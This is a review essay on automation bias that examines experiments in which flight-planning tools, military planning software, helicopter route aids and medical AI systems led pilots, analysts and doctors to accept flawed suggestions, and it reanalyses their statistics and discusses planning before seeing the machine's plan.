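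Yet the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, a summary of the same research, reports that people who saw advice first were more influenced by bad advice than people who judged first. Those who judged first also did not shift their judgments away from good advice. Both results make sense if people who see advice first treat it as a starting point that needs some correction. They would then correct good advice that they should leave alone and correct bad advice too little.

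The pilots showed little sign of moving away from the computer's plan. Most of those with a route finder accepted its route from Portland unchanged, and the four pilots in the automatic group who chose the eastern route to San Antonio did so after looking at others. This may be partly because changing a route took effort. Changing an estimate from 1830 to 1840 takes no work, but a pilot who wanted to move the eastern route away from the storms had to change the limits and search again, or draw a new route leg by leg.

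## Has the effect appeared in other planning tasks?

Before a battle, military intelligence analysts sketch the ways the enemy might place its units, called enemy courses of action. Commanders then test their own plans against each sketch. *Weasel*, by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, describes a program that lists every arrangement consistent with an analyst's assumptions about the terrain, the enemy's forces and its habits. They tested the program partly to find out whether the flight-planning result held in another field, and their experiment is the closest thing to a replication of that result.

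### Listing what the enemy might do

Eighteen people with experience in the US Army or Air Force took part. Hayes and colleagues classed the five with at least six years of service as experts and the other 13 as intermediates. Everyone drew up a set of enemy courses of action for each of three scenarios, and two evaluators with Army experience scored each set from 1 to 10. In the third scenario, Weasel's set was incomplete because it had no arrangement in which the enemy defended every approach.

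Participants used a different method for each scenario. In one, they drew up a set by hand and then had to choose between it and Weasel's. In another, they drew up a set by hand and could revise it after seeing Weasel's. In the third, they saw Weasel's set first and then drew up their own, with the freedom to copy from Weasel's.

Weasel improved scores overall (p = 0.018). Most of the gain came from the intermediates, whose sets became about as good as the experts', while the experts' scores did not change significantly. Even in the scenario where Weasel's set was incomplete, average scores rose slightly, though chance could easily explain the rise (p = 0.51). The evaluators scored Weasel's own set very low in that scenario, so most participants can't simply have adopted it.

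Some participants did repeat Weasel's mistake, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. It first gives the number as three of the 18, but the next sentence says three of "the five" who made the omission were experts. A later passage also counts five and identifies which of them had worked by hand first, so five is more likely. Only one person made the same omission when working by hand. If the design was balanced, 12 of the 18 started this scenario by hand, so the omission rate was about 8% by hand and 28% with Weasel.

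Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete set of options may be less dangerous than a single risky route, since Weasel's users did not do worse on average. But Smith and colleagues counted how many pilots accepted a poor route rather than averaging the quality of their plans, and Weasel's users did do worse by that kind of count.

Hayes and colleagues concluded that the order of work made no difference to whether people repeated the omission. Two of the three ways of working began by hand, so roughly 4 of 12 people who worked by hand first repeated it, compared with 1 of 6 who saw Weasel's set first. If order had no effect, a split at least this uneven would arise about 60% of the time. But these numbers are also compatible with planning by hand first making people less likely or more likely to repeat the omission.

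Hayes and colleagues also thought, mistakenly, that this result contradicted the flight-planning study. They said the earlier team had weakened the effect by delaying the computer's solution until people had explored the problem, but no group in that study had to plan alone first.

Of the four who worked by hand first, at most one had left out the arrangements missing from Weasel's set, so at least three began with a set that included them and ended with one that did not. This may be because some participants had to choose one whole set, so anyone who preferred Weasel's had to accept its gap as well. Hayes and colleagues do not report how many of the four had to choose and how many could revise. If some could revise and still dropped a good option of their own, that would be much stronger evidence that a machine's plan can displace a person's judgment.

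### A helicopter route that missed the gap

In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022) studied route planning again with a design that avoids several weaknesses of the original experiment. Eight helicopter pilots flew a simulator between waypoints, avoiding circular areas of bad weather with limited fuel. Each pilot used three displays. One showed only a map with the weather, the waypoints and the straight lines between them. Another added a suggested route, the shortest safe one the program could find. The third marked every place where a pilot could safely make a single turn, with rings showing the extra distance, and left the choice to the pilot.

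The program considered only routes with at most one turn between waypoints. Friesen and colleagues chose this limit so that pilots could quickly learn where the program stopped being reliable. They then built two situations outside this limit. In one, the shortest route ran through a gap between two areas of bad weather and needed two turns. In the other, a new area of bad weather appeared on the map, but the program ignored it.

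Every pilot faced both situations with all three displays, and the courses were rotated so that pilots would not recognise them. An unusually careful pilot therefore affected all three results equally. Unlike the San Antonio flight, the task had a definite right answer, which was the shortest safe route. The table shows how many of the eight pilots chose that route.

| Situation | Map only | Suggested route | Possible turning points |
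|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter route through a gap | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| New weather that the program ignored | 6 | 4 | 7 |

Friesen and colleagues report a total of 14 good choices out of 16 for each display without a suggestion. The 6 and the 7 in the bottom row follow from those totals.

All eight pilots found the gap when they had only the map, so it was not hard to see. Six of them missed it when the display suggested a longer route. If the suggestion made no difference, the six pilots whose results changed would all change in the same direction only about 3% of the time. This is the clearest evidence so far that a machine's plan can make experienced people overlook a better one.

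The result for the new weather is weaker. Friesen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.018, which is above the stricter threshold of 0.01 that they set because they ran several tests. That value also looks too low, because the test they used gives a p-value of at least about 0.10 for counts of six, four and seven out of eight.

In the new weather conditions, the suggested route ran straight through the bad weather, and the pilots knew it was wrong. Half of them still kept to its side and added a detour, although going around the other side was shorter. Insufficient adjustment predicts this, but it doesn't explain why so many airline pilots took the computer's route from Portland unchanged. Perhaps people adjust a machine's plan only when something forces them to.

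The pilots also triggered the suggestion themselves by pressing a button on the control stick. A tool that makes suggestions on request can therefore mislead people too, at least when asking takes no effort and has become routine.

Friesen and colleagues left one pilot out of the fuel analysis because of trouble with the controls. Three of the remaining seven wrongly predicted that they had enough fuel for the leg when they used the suggested route, while none did so with only the map. All three had chosen the longer way around the new weather. Yet pilots said they felt most confident with the display that suggested a route, and their ratings of it stayed high even when the new weather made its advice wrong. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a planning aid improves plans.

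### Plans and instructions in an emergency

In an emergency, a pilot may need a new plan for the rest of the flight that specifies every turn, descent and change of speed. Chen and Pritchett (2001) studied software that helps produce such plans in *Development and Evaluation of a Cockpit Decision-Aid for Emergency Trajectory Generation*. Pritchett (2001) describes the experiment in more detail in *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures*.

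Twelve airline pilots each flew six simulated emergencies, such as a stuck rudder or smoke in the cabin. They had 15 minutes to plan an approach before they took the controls. In two emergencies, they had only paper charts. In another two, they could enter their own plan, and the software predicted the aircraft's path. In the remaining two, the software also presented a finished plan at the start, which they could accept, change or delete.

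Pilots who used the software to check their own plans took longer to land than those with charts alone, and they rated planning as harder work. A clumsy keyboard interface caused part of the problem. The finished plans did not make landings significantly faster than charts did, but pilots preferred them by a wide margin. Making people plan for themselves can therefore add time and effort, and in a fire a few extra minutes in the air could matter more than a somewhat better plan.

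In *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid*, Watts and Christmann (2012) tested a dial that let pilots manually sort the most promising landing sites. The dial improved the choice of site in most cases. Pilots took longer with it on average, but they finished sooner in unfamiliar emergencies.

After the six emergencies, Chen and Pritchett's pilots each flew a seventh in which the planning software was wrong about the aircraft. Damage had reduced the aircraft's ability to turn left, but the software calculated as if the opposite were true. Four pilots had only charts and eight had the software. Four of those eight appeared to follow its plan, and three of the four overshot the radio beam that lines an aircraft up with the runway. Two of the remaining eight pilots, including those with only charts, also overshot it. Following the plan added about three minutes and 12 nautical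 miles on average.

The numbers are too small to rule out chance (p ≈ 0.22), and the pilots who followed the software had chosen to do so. The mistake also differs from the one on the way to San Antonio, where a pilot could see two storms beside the eastern route. A plan built on a wrong model of the aircraft could look sound until the first left turn.

Pritchett's report describes another experiment in which participants could readily see evidence against the machine. Twelve Army helicopter pilots dealt with a series of failures in a full-motion simulator, with an extra screen that described each problem. In the last failure, the first of the helicopter's two engines was losing power, but the screen showed a failure in the second and an instruction to shut it down. The torque gauges contradicted the screen, though another reading seemed at first glance to support it.

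Four pilots shut down the good engine without checking and crashed. Two others began to follow the screen, noticed the conflict and recovered. One reduced power on the good engine, then stopped and landed, saying that he "could not resolve the conflict". Only five disregarded the screen from the start. All 12 had correctly handled a similar failure of the other engine earlier in the session.

The pilots may have trusted the screen more because of the failure just before this one. The screen had correctly warned of damage that no other instrument showed, so following it without confirmation was right. As with the flight to San Antonio, the order never varied, so nobody can tell how much the screen's earlier accuracy mattered.

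An instruction to shut down an engine is simpler than a plan, and the pilot doesn't need to think of alternatives. But it allows a comparison between telling people what is wrong and telling them what to do. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) made that comparison for aircraft icing in *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*. Ice can make either the wing or the tail stall, and the two stalls require nearly opposite recoveries.

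Sarter and Schroeder divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that recommended a response. The aids were right 70% of the time. Either display helped pilots when its information was accurate but left them worse off than having no aid when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information hurt performance more when it came as a command, and when the kind of icing was unfamiliar.

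The stall rate was 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. If the aid is wrong on a fraction $p$ of occasions, it breaks even when

$$0.18(1-p) + 0.89p = 0.30$$

which gives $p \approx 0.17$. On these figures, an aid that is wrong more than about one time in six causes more stalls than it prevents. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, the expected stall rate is about 39%. The break-even point is close to the one in five that follows from Skitka's results with students, and it depends on the same assumption that people would not grow warier.

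### Planning in a hurry

A planner with little time has more reason to want a machine's plan and less chance to check it. Johnson, Kuchar and colleagues (2002) measured both effects of time pressure in *Interaction of automation and time pressure in a route replanning task*. People had to redraw a route on a screen after the map suddenly changed. They had 20 to 55 seconds in one experiment and 20 to 125 seconds in the other. Some had no help, while others had automation that reduced their exposure to hazards, met limits on fuel and arrival time, or did both.

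The less time people had, the more the automation helped. But people given the fullest help were reluctant to depart from the suggested route, even when they could still have improved it considerably.

Automation that handled only hazards, or only fuel and time, led to more routing errors than either full automation or none. Like the flight-planning tool, this partial automation left out something that mattered. People may have paid less attention to what it left out, or they may have found it slower to repair a partly suitable route than to draw a new one. The error counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

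Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues (2010) found in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* that people planning missile strikes asked for the automation's help significantly more often under time pressure, though their strategies did not clearly change. A tool that shows plans only on request may therefore work much like a machine-first tool when planners are short of time.

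Following a machine's advice more often helps when the machine is usually right. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. When they had to hurry, they followed the aid and did at least as well as it would have alone. The paper's own experiment suggests that this benefit appears only when the search target is hard to find. Both studies tested visual search, so they show how time pressure affects compliance with a single answer but provide little evidence about how it affects people's judgment of a plan with many steps.

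Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether time pressure makes people miss bad proposals. Management by consent means that the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents under different amounts of time pressure while air traffic control sent them instructions. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation proposed to carry out a workable instruction in the wrong way.

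Pilots often missed the conflict and so let the proposed action go ahead, especially under time pressure. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that they did particularly badly when the conflict lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction. To catch that kind of error, a pilot has to know what the automation is about to do as well as what the controller wants.

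Extra time does not always make it easier to step in, because the evidence against a plan may arrive only as events unfold. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods took controllers, pilots and dispatchers through invented incidents in a proposed air traffic system where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would act only in exceptional cases. Controllers found it hard to justify acting before a problem was clear, but also hard to take over once the situation was already getting worse. A planner who suspects that a storm will move faces a similar difficulty, because the best time to reject the route is before anyone can prove it is bad.

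### When planners turn the machine down

People outside the laboratory can reject many of the plans that machines offer them. The science journalist Karen Kwon reports in *Aerospace America* that Alaska Airlines dispatchers accepted 32% of the route changes that Flyways, an AI tool, suggested during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020.

Dispatchers accepted Flyways' suggestions far less often than airline pilots with a route finder accepted the computer's sound route from Portland. One possible reason is that Flyways sends its suggestions, such as a small change that would save seven minutes in a better wind, while a dispatcher is already planning a route. The dispatcher therefore often has a plan to compare with the machine's, as in a human-first arrangement. Another possible reason is that dispatchers at the airline handle about 20 flights each, so a small saving on one may not seem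 worth the interruption.

The 32% figure doesn't show whether the dispatchers judged well, because they may have rejected mostly poor suggestions or mostly good ones. Finding out would require independent ratings of the routes. The airline credits Flyways with saving an average of 2.7 minutes per flight between January and September 2022, so at least some of the accepted changes were probably useful.

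Kwon gives no acceptance rate for the period after the trial, and a higher rate would be hard to interpret. When dispatchers dismiss a suggestion, Flyways prompts them for a reason, and the developers use the answers to improve the software. It could come to suggest better routes, or just routes that dispatchers are more likely to accept, though the developers filter out some of this data so that Flyways does not merely copy its users. Dispatchers could also accept more suggestions because they grow less careful as they get used to the tool.

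Chen and Pritchett's pilots turned down finished plans as well. Some said they doubted the plans were valid or did not know how the software had produced them. Their priorities also changed with the emergency. With smoke, fire or a sick passenger on board, several pilots exceeded the flap speed limits to land sooner, whereas pilots of damaged aircraft were more cautious. Software that always stays within the published limits will offer some pilots a safe plan that is slower than they want. Rejecting such a plan may be a sensible choice about goals, even if a researcher counts it as underuse.

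### Experience and the kind of error

Greater experience did not reliably protect people from bad proposals. Three of the five experts who used Weasel repeated its omission, compared with two of the 13 intermediates. The difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10), but it does not suggest that experts were safer. Experts also drew up better sets by hand, so a bad proposal could worsen their work more. The helicopter pilots who followed the false engine warning had about as much flying time as those who did not.

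Knowing the particular situation may matter more than years of service. Wrong advice about icing did the most damage when the icing was unfamiliar. In Pritchett's helicopter study, pilots facing a failure they had trained for needed only to know which failure it was, while more detailed advice helped them with failures they had not trained for. The people who benefit most from a machine's advice may therefore be the least able to notice when it is wrong. Familiarity does not always prevent mistakes, however, since the pilots who shut down the good engine had handled a similar failure correctly earlier that day.

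The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the type of mistake in the machine's proposal. The table compares how often people went along with a flawed proposal with how often others, or the same people at another time, made the same choice without seeing it. The Weasel figures assume a balanced design.

| Task | Flaw in the proposal | With the proposal | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to San Antonio, shown automatically | Passed between two severe storms | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
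| Enemy courses of action | Left out one type of arrangement | 5 of 18 | 1 of 12 |
| Helicopter route | Missed a shorter way through a gap | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Helicopter route | Ignored new bad weather | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The groups are small and the tasks differ, so the exact sizes of the gaps mean little. But the effect is in the same direction in all four rows, which cover airline pilots, soldiers and helicopter pilots, and programs built by three separate teams. The San Antonio result is therefore unlikely to have come only from one weather map.

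The largest difference came from a proposed route that was safe but longer than necessary. This counts against Hayes and colleagues' suggestion that leaving out an option is the milder kind of error, although helicopter pilots who missed the gap in the weather only flew farther than they needed to. The tasks also differed. Weasel's users had to list possibilities, so looking for missing ones was part of the job, and most of them included the arrangements Weasel had left out. The helicopter pilots needed only one route and chose it while flying by hand. They found nothing wrong with the proposed route when they checked it against the weather, and they could notice the gap only if they kept looking for another way through.

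## Do suggestions from current AI mislead experts in the same way?

The planning aids in those experiments followed rules that programmers had written, whereas most AI tools now learn from data. Researchers have tested how these newer tools affect experts mainly in medicine, where the expert reads an image or names a disease and rarely draws up a plan. Participants usually receive both correct and incorrect suggestions, so gains and harms can appear in the same experiment. But in many of these experiments nobody worked without AI, so it is impossible to tell whether the gains or the harms were larger.

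### Pathologists and an AI that counts tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour-cell percentages in 20 images of stained tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's figures. The AI was a working image-recognition model they had trained on one collection of breast-cancer images. It was very accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest.

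On average the AI helped. With no time limit, the experts' estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and by 11.7 points with the AI.

The results were less favourable for the decision that depends on the estimate. One method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 judgments made with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one 38 times. That difference could easily be chance, but the result shows that an AI can reduce the average error without improving the decision. This is possible because an estimate can move closer to the truth without crossing the threshold, while a small shift in the wrong direction near the threshold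 can change the answer.

Those 38 cases are the 7% that Rosbach and colleagues call automation bias. The percentage is low partly because it is calculated over all the images, including those on which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. If the AI was on the wrong side of the line for five of the 20 images, for example, the experts saw 140 misleading estimates and abandoned a correct judgment after at least 27% of them. But some of the 38 cases would have happened anyway. Nobody judged the images a second time without AI, and an expert's estimate for the same image may well cross the line unaided, going from 27% one day to 23% two weeks later.

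The missing comparison also affects the measure of anchoring. On a variant of the weight of advice that runs from 0 to 1, the experts averaged 0.51, about halfway to the AI's estimate. This variant ignores the direction of a change, so an expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 35% scores 0.17 despite moving away from the advice. A regression that takes direction into account gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate 0.55. Even 0.44 may be too high. Both estimates were based on the same tissue and tended toward the true value, so an expert who judged the image again without seeing the AI's number would often end up nearer to it.

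The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first attempt, and 0.30 when it was farther away. Some of this difference probably reflects good judgment about when to trust the AI. Making a second estimate would also produce part of it, since an expert whose first attempt was unusually bad would tend to do better the second time even without help.

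The experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the images, and they relied on the AI somewhat more for those, with an average of 0.54 compared with 0.48 (p = 0.017). They overturned correct judgments equally often in both conditions, 19 times in 280. In those cases, their estimates were off by 27.8 points when they were hurried and 19.4 points when they were not. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with 19 cases in each condition, the difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.19). The AI also helped the experts at least as much when they were hurried, cutting their average error from 15.3 points to 12.2.

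More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which is an advantage only when the AI is wrong. The gap between those with under five years' experience and those with over 15 was about 0.17 on the same scale, though only two of the 28 experts had under five years' experience.

### Checking one suggestion after another

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied people whose only task was to accept or correct an AI's answers. Their 2,784 participants were online workers, not experts. Each saw ten tables from company reports, with a greenhouse-gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves so they could control the errors.

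How often people caught an error depended strongly on its type. They corrected 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for counting emissions. With so few tables, each percentage may reflect a particular table as much as a type of error. Still, the ordering fits the argument about brittle planning aids, because reviewers did worst when they needed knowledge they couldn't get by glancing at the figures.

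Participants also rejected fewer suggestions when doing so took more effort. Beck and colleagues asked half of their participants to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This group accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones. Rejecting the computer's route took the pilots even more effort, since they usually had to draw another.

Participants with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall than sceptical ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 seconds compared with 55).

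### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) is the standard reference on AI and experts. In its experiment, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the usual scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

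*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, gives the results by radiologists' experience. Each group rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these drops combine the help from correct suggestions with the damage from wrong ones, although they are often quoted as the harm that AI does.

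In the 2025 study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans from 20 cases with and without an AI that marked suspected aneurysms, some of them falsely. For the falsely marked cases, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Because the readers also worked without AI, these results show harm more clearly than the mammography figures do. But if the readers were evenly divided, there were only three at each experience level, so one careful specialist could account for much of the apparent protection from experience.

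Language models produce whole arguments as well as labels, and a doctor can question them. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

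Those doctors scored 73.3% on a rubric that covered possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next diagnostic steps. The doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The loss may have been larger for doctors who looked at the advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

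The trial shows that neither training nor freedom to ignore the AI was enough to protect these doctors. Because every doctor had received the training and none worked without AI, the trial doesn't show whether the training helped or whether doctors would have done better without AI. A model with errors in half of its answers is also much less reliable than one that doctors would choose to use.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either sound or deliberately wrong. The residents assigned each case a BI-RADS category, then chose between annual screening, short-term follow-up, more imaging and biopsy. The researchers scored the category and the choice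 separately.

| Residents | Decision | Sound AI estimate | Wrong AI estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | Category | 57% correct | 39% correct |
| Early-stage | Next step | 77% correct | 45% correct |
| Advanced | Category | 88% correct | 85% correct |
| Advanced | Next step | 91% correct | 89% correct |

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that wrong advice affects the choice of action more than the label. The figures for early-stage residents are consistent with this, but the researchers tested each decision separately and did not test whether one drop was larger than the other. Experience made a much clearer difference. The advanced residents had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, which supports the earlier suggestion that familiarity with the kind of case protects people better than years of service do.

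*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 health professionals that measured the effects of correct and incorrect AI support against a baseline without AI. Correct support raised the chance of a right decision tenfold, and incorrect support reduced accuracy below the baseline. The tenfold figure must refer to odds unless the professionals were right less than 10% of the time on their own.

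### Better than the doctor, worse than the AI

Doctors can also fail to use advice that is better than their own judgment. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to a language model, while the rest had conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, which is not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

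Following bad advice and ignoring good advice are the same failure, since in both cases the person can't tell which suggestions to trust. This ability determines whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. To find out whether they do, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

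People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, for example, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, while people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's advice. On another task in the same experiment, classifying pictures of birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

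Their analysis also distinguished decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, from creation tasks, where they produce something open-ended. Combinations showed losses on decisions (*g* = −0.27) and an apparent gain on creation (*g* = 0.19), although the gain was not significantly different from zero. Planning involves both, so the average for either is a poor guide to it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, since few experiments measured the AI's performance alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without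 outlying experiments. Its margin of error overlaps widely with that of the 2024 figure, so it doesn't show that human-AI combinations are getting worse. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that doctors with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

In an exploratory comparison, combinations of people and AI did better in experiments where each handled different parts of the task. The sketching version of the flight-planning software divided the work in roughly this way, with the pilot choosing the path and the computer calculating the fuel and times.

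These experiments are behind the current technology. Doctors consulted language models from the GPT-4 family, while the agent that read the 420 papers ran on GPT-6 Astra, and peer review adds to the delay. Results on how well a person and an AI do together may therefore be out of date. Results with planted errors stay relevant longer, because they measure how people respond to a wrong answer, not how often a model gives one. But a better model's own errors may look quite different from the ones researchers plant.

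### What happens as errors become rarer

A more reliable AI changes what checking can achieve. Let $r$ be the share of suggestions that are right, $c$ the share of wrong suggestions that a reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of right suggestions that the reviewer mistakenly changes. After review, the share of right answers is

$$r(1-f) + (1-r)c$$

Reviewing the AI's suggestions gives better results than accepting them all only if $(1-r)c > rf$, where $r$ is the share of suggestions that are right, $c$ is the share of wrong ones the reviewer corrects, and $f$ is the share of right ones the reviewer spoils. If the AI is right 70% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 60% of its errors must spoil fewer than 26% of its right suggestions to improve the results. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer must spoil fewer than 0.6%. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when the AI was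 the stronger party, as one would expect if few people meet such a standard.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which is more reasonable for labeling than for planning routes between thunderstorms. If leaving a wrong suggestion uncorrected does 50 times as much harm as spoiling a correct one, the reviewer in the second case can spoil up to 30% of correct suggestions and still do more good than harm.

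People also have less to learn from when errors are rarer. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a wrong suggestion in roughly one of every three or four mammograms after the first ten. If an AI errs in 1% of cases, a person has a 37% chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases. It is uncertain whether this makes people check less. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. But in Beck and colleagues' own experiment, it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Perhaps many participants did not notice the early errors and so could not learn from them.

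People often need to be told the right answer before they can learn from a mistake. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants received this feedback in only ten. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in those ten, but the evidence was tentative, and the advantage appeared only where the AI also explained its answers. None of the papers directly compared groups with and without feedback. Most also reported only average performance, which hides any improvement over the session. Such experiments may therefore underestimate how well people could use AI after practice with quick feedback.

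There is some evidence that people look less closely when AI is available. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists spent an average of 13 seconds on an examination with AI support and 21 seconds without it. With AI, they raised fewer false alarms but also missed more cancers. The study compared AI only with no AI, so it can't show whether people look even less closely as the AI improves.

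The errors that better models still make may also be harder to spot. Suppose an AI makes 300 errors, 100 of each type that Beck and colleagues tested. At the rates they found, reviewers would miss 18 wrong digits, 23 figures from the wrong place and 69 errors about the rules, or 110 in all. If a better model made only the 100 errors about the rules, reviewers would still miss 69. The share they caught would fall from 63% to 31%, even if they were just as careful as before.

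It is unclear whether the errors that remain in better models are the harder ones. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant improved results overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. The experiment shows where one tool's errors do harm, but not how errors shift as tools improve. To test the whole argument, researchers would have to give similar experts the same task with AI at several levels of reliability and follow them for months, which none of the experiments described here did.

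A more reliable AI can still be safer, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, errors remain in 4% of cases. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, errors remain in only 1% of cases even when nobody checks it. Greater reliability would increase the total harm only if the remaining errors were much worse, or if people trusted the AI enough to start using it for riskier decisions.

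### From labels to plans

None of the experiments with wrong suggestions asked people to judge a whole plan.

| Material | What people produced | Type of task | Compared with work without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images | Percentage of tumour cells | Score | Yes |
| Company tables | Acceptance or rejection of a figure | Label | No |
| Mammograms | Category of suspicion | Label | No |
| Brain scans | Rating of a suspected aneurysm | Score | Yes |
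| Written breast-imaging cases | Category and one of four next steps | Label and single decision | No |
| Written medical cases | Diagnoses, evidence and next steps | Diagnosis | No |

Trained people sometimes accept a machine's wrong answer even when they have the evidence and knowledge to reject it. Of the findings from older planning aids, this one carries over best to current AI. It has now appeared with real image-recognition models, invented AI suggestions and altered advice from a language model. It doesn't seem to depend on how the machine produced its answer.

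The size of the effect in radiologists can't be used to predict its size in planners. It could be larger for planners, because they have to think of the alternatives themselves, while a radiologist can see the other BI-RADS categories on the form. It could also be smaller, because a plan gives people more to check than a single number does. Studies of labels, which are either right or wrong, are also weak evidence of how people weigh a safer route against a faster one.

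The closest evidence about plans in ordinary practice comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which consultations PreA had assisted, and did little better than chance. The treatment plans in the notes did not differ significantly either. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote, but that is too strong, because the notes would look the same if doctors had copied suggestions that mostly matched what they would have written anyway. The researchers also did not insert errors into PreA's suggestions, and a comparison of all the notes would probably not reveal a few bad suggestions that doctors had accepted.

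## Is it better to plan before seeing the machine's plan?

A popular remedy for misleading proposals is human-first order, in which people commit to their own plan or answer before seeing the machine's. A fair test varies only the order and includes some wrong advice. Few experiments do both, and the closest ones asked people for diagnoses or other short answers rather than plans.

### Protection against wrong advice

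The fairest test comes from Fogliato and colleagues, who asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and mark which of 33 possible findings each showed. An image-recognition model estimated how likely each finding was and flagged those it rated at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the model's output alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing the same output, and could then revise their diagnoses.

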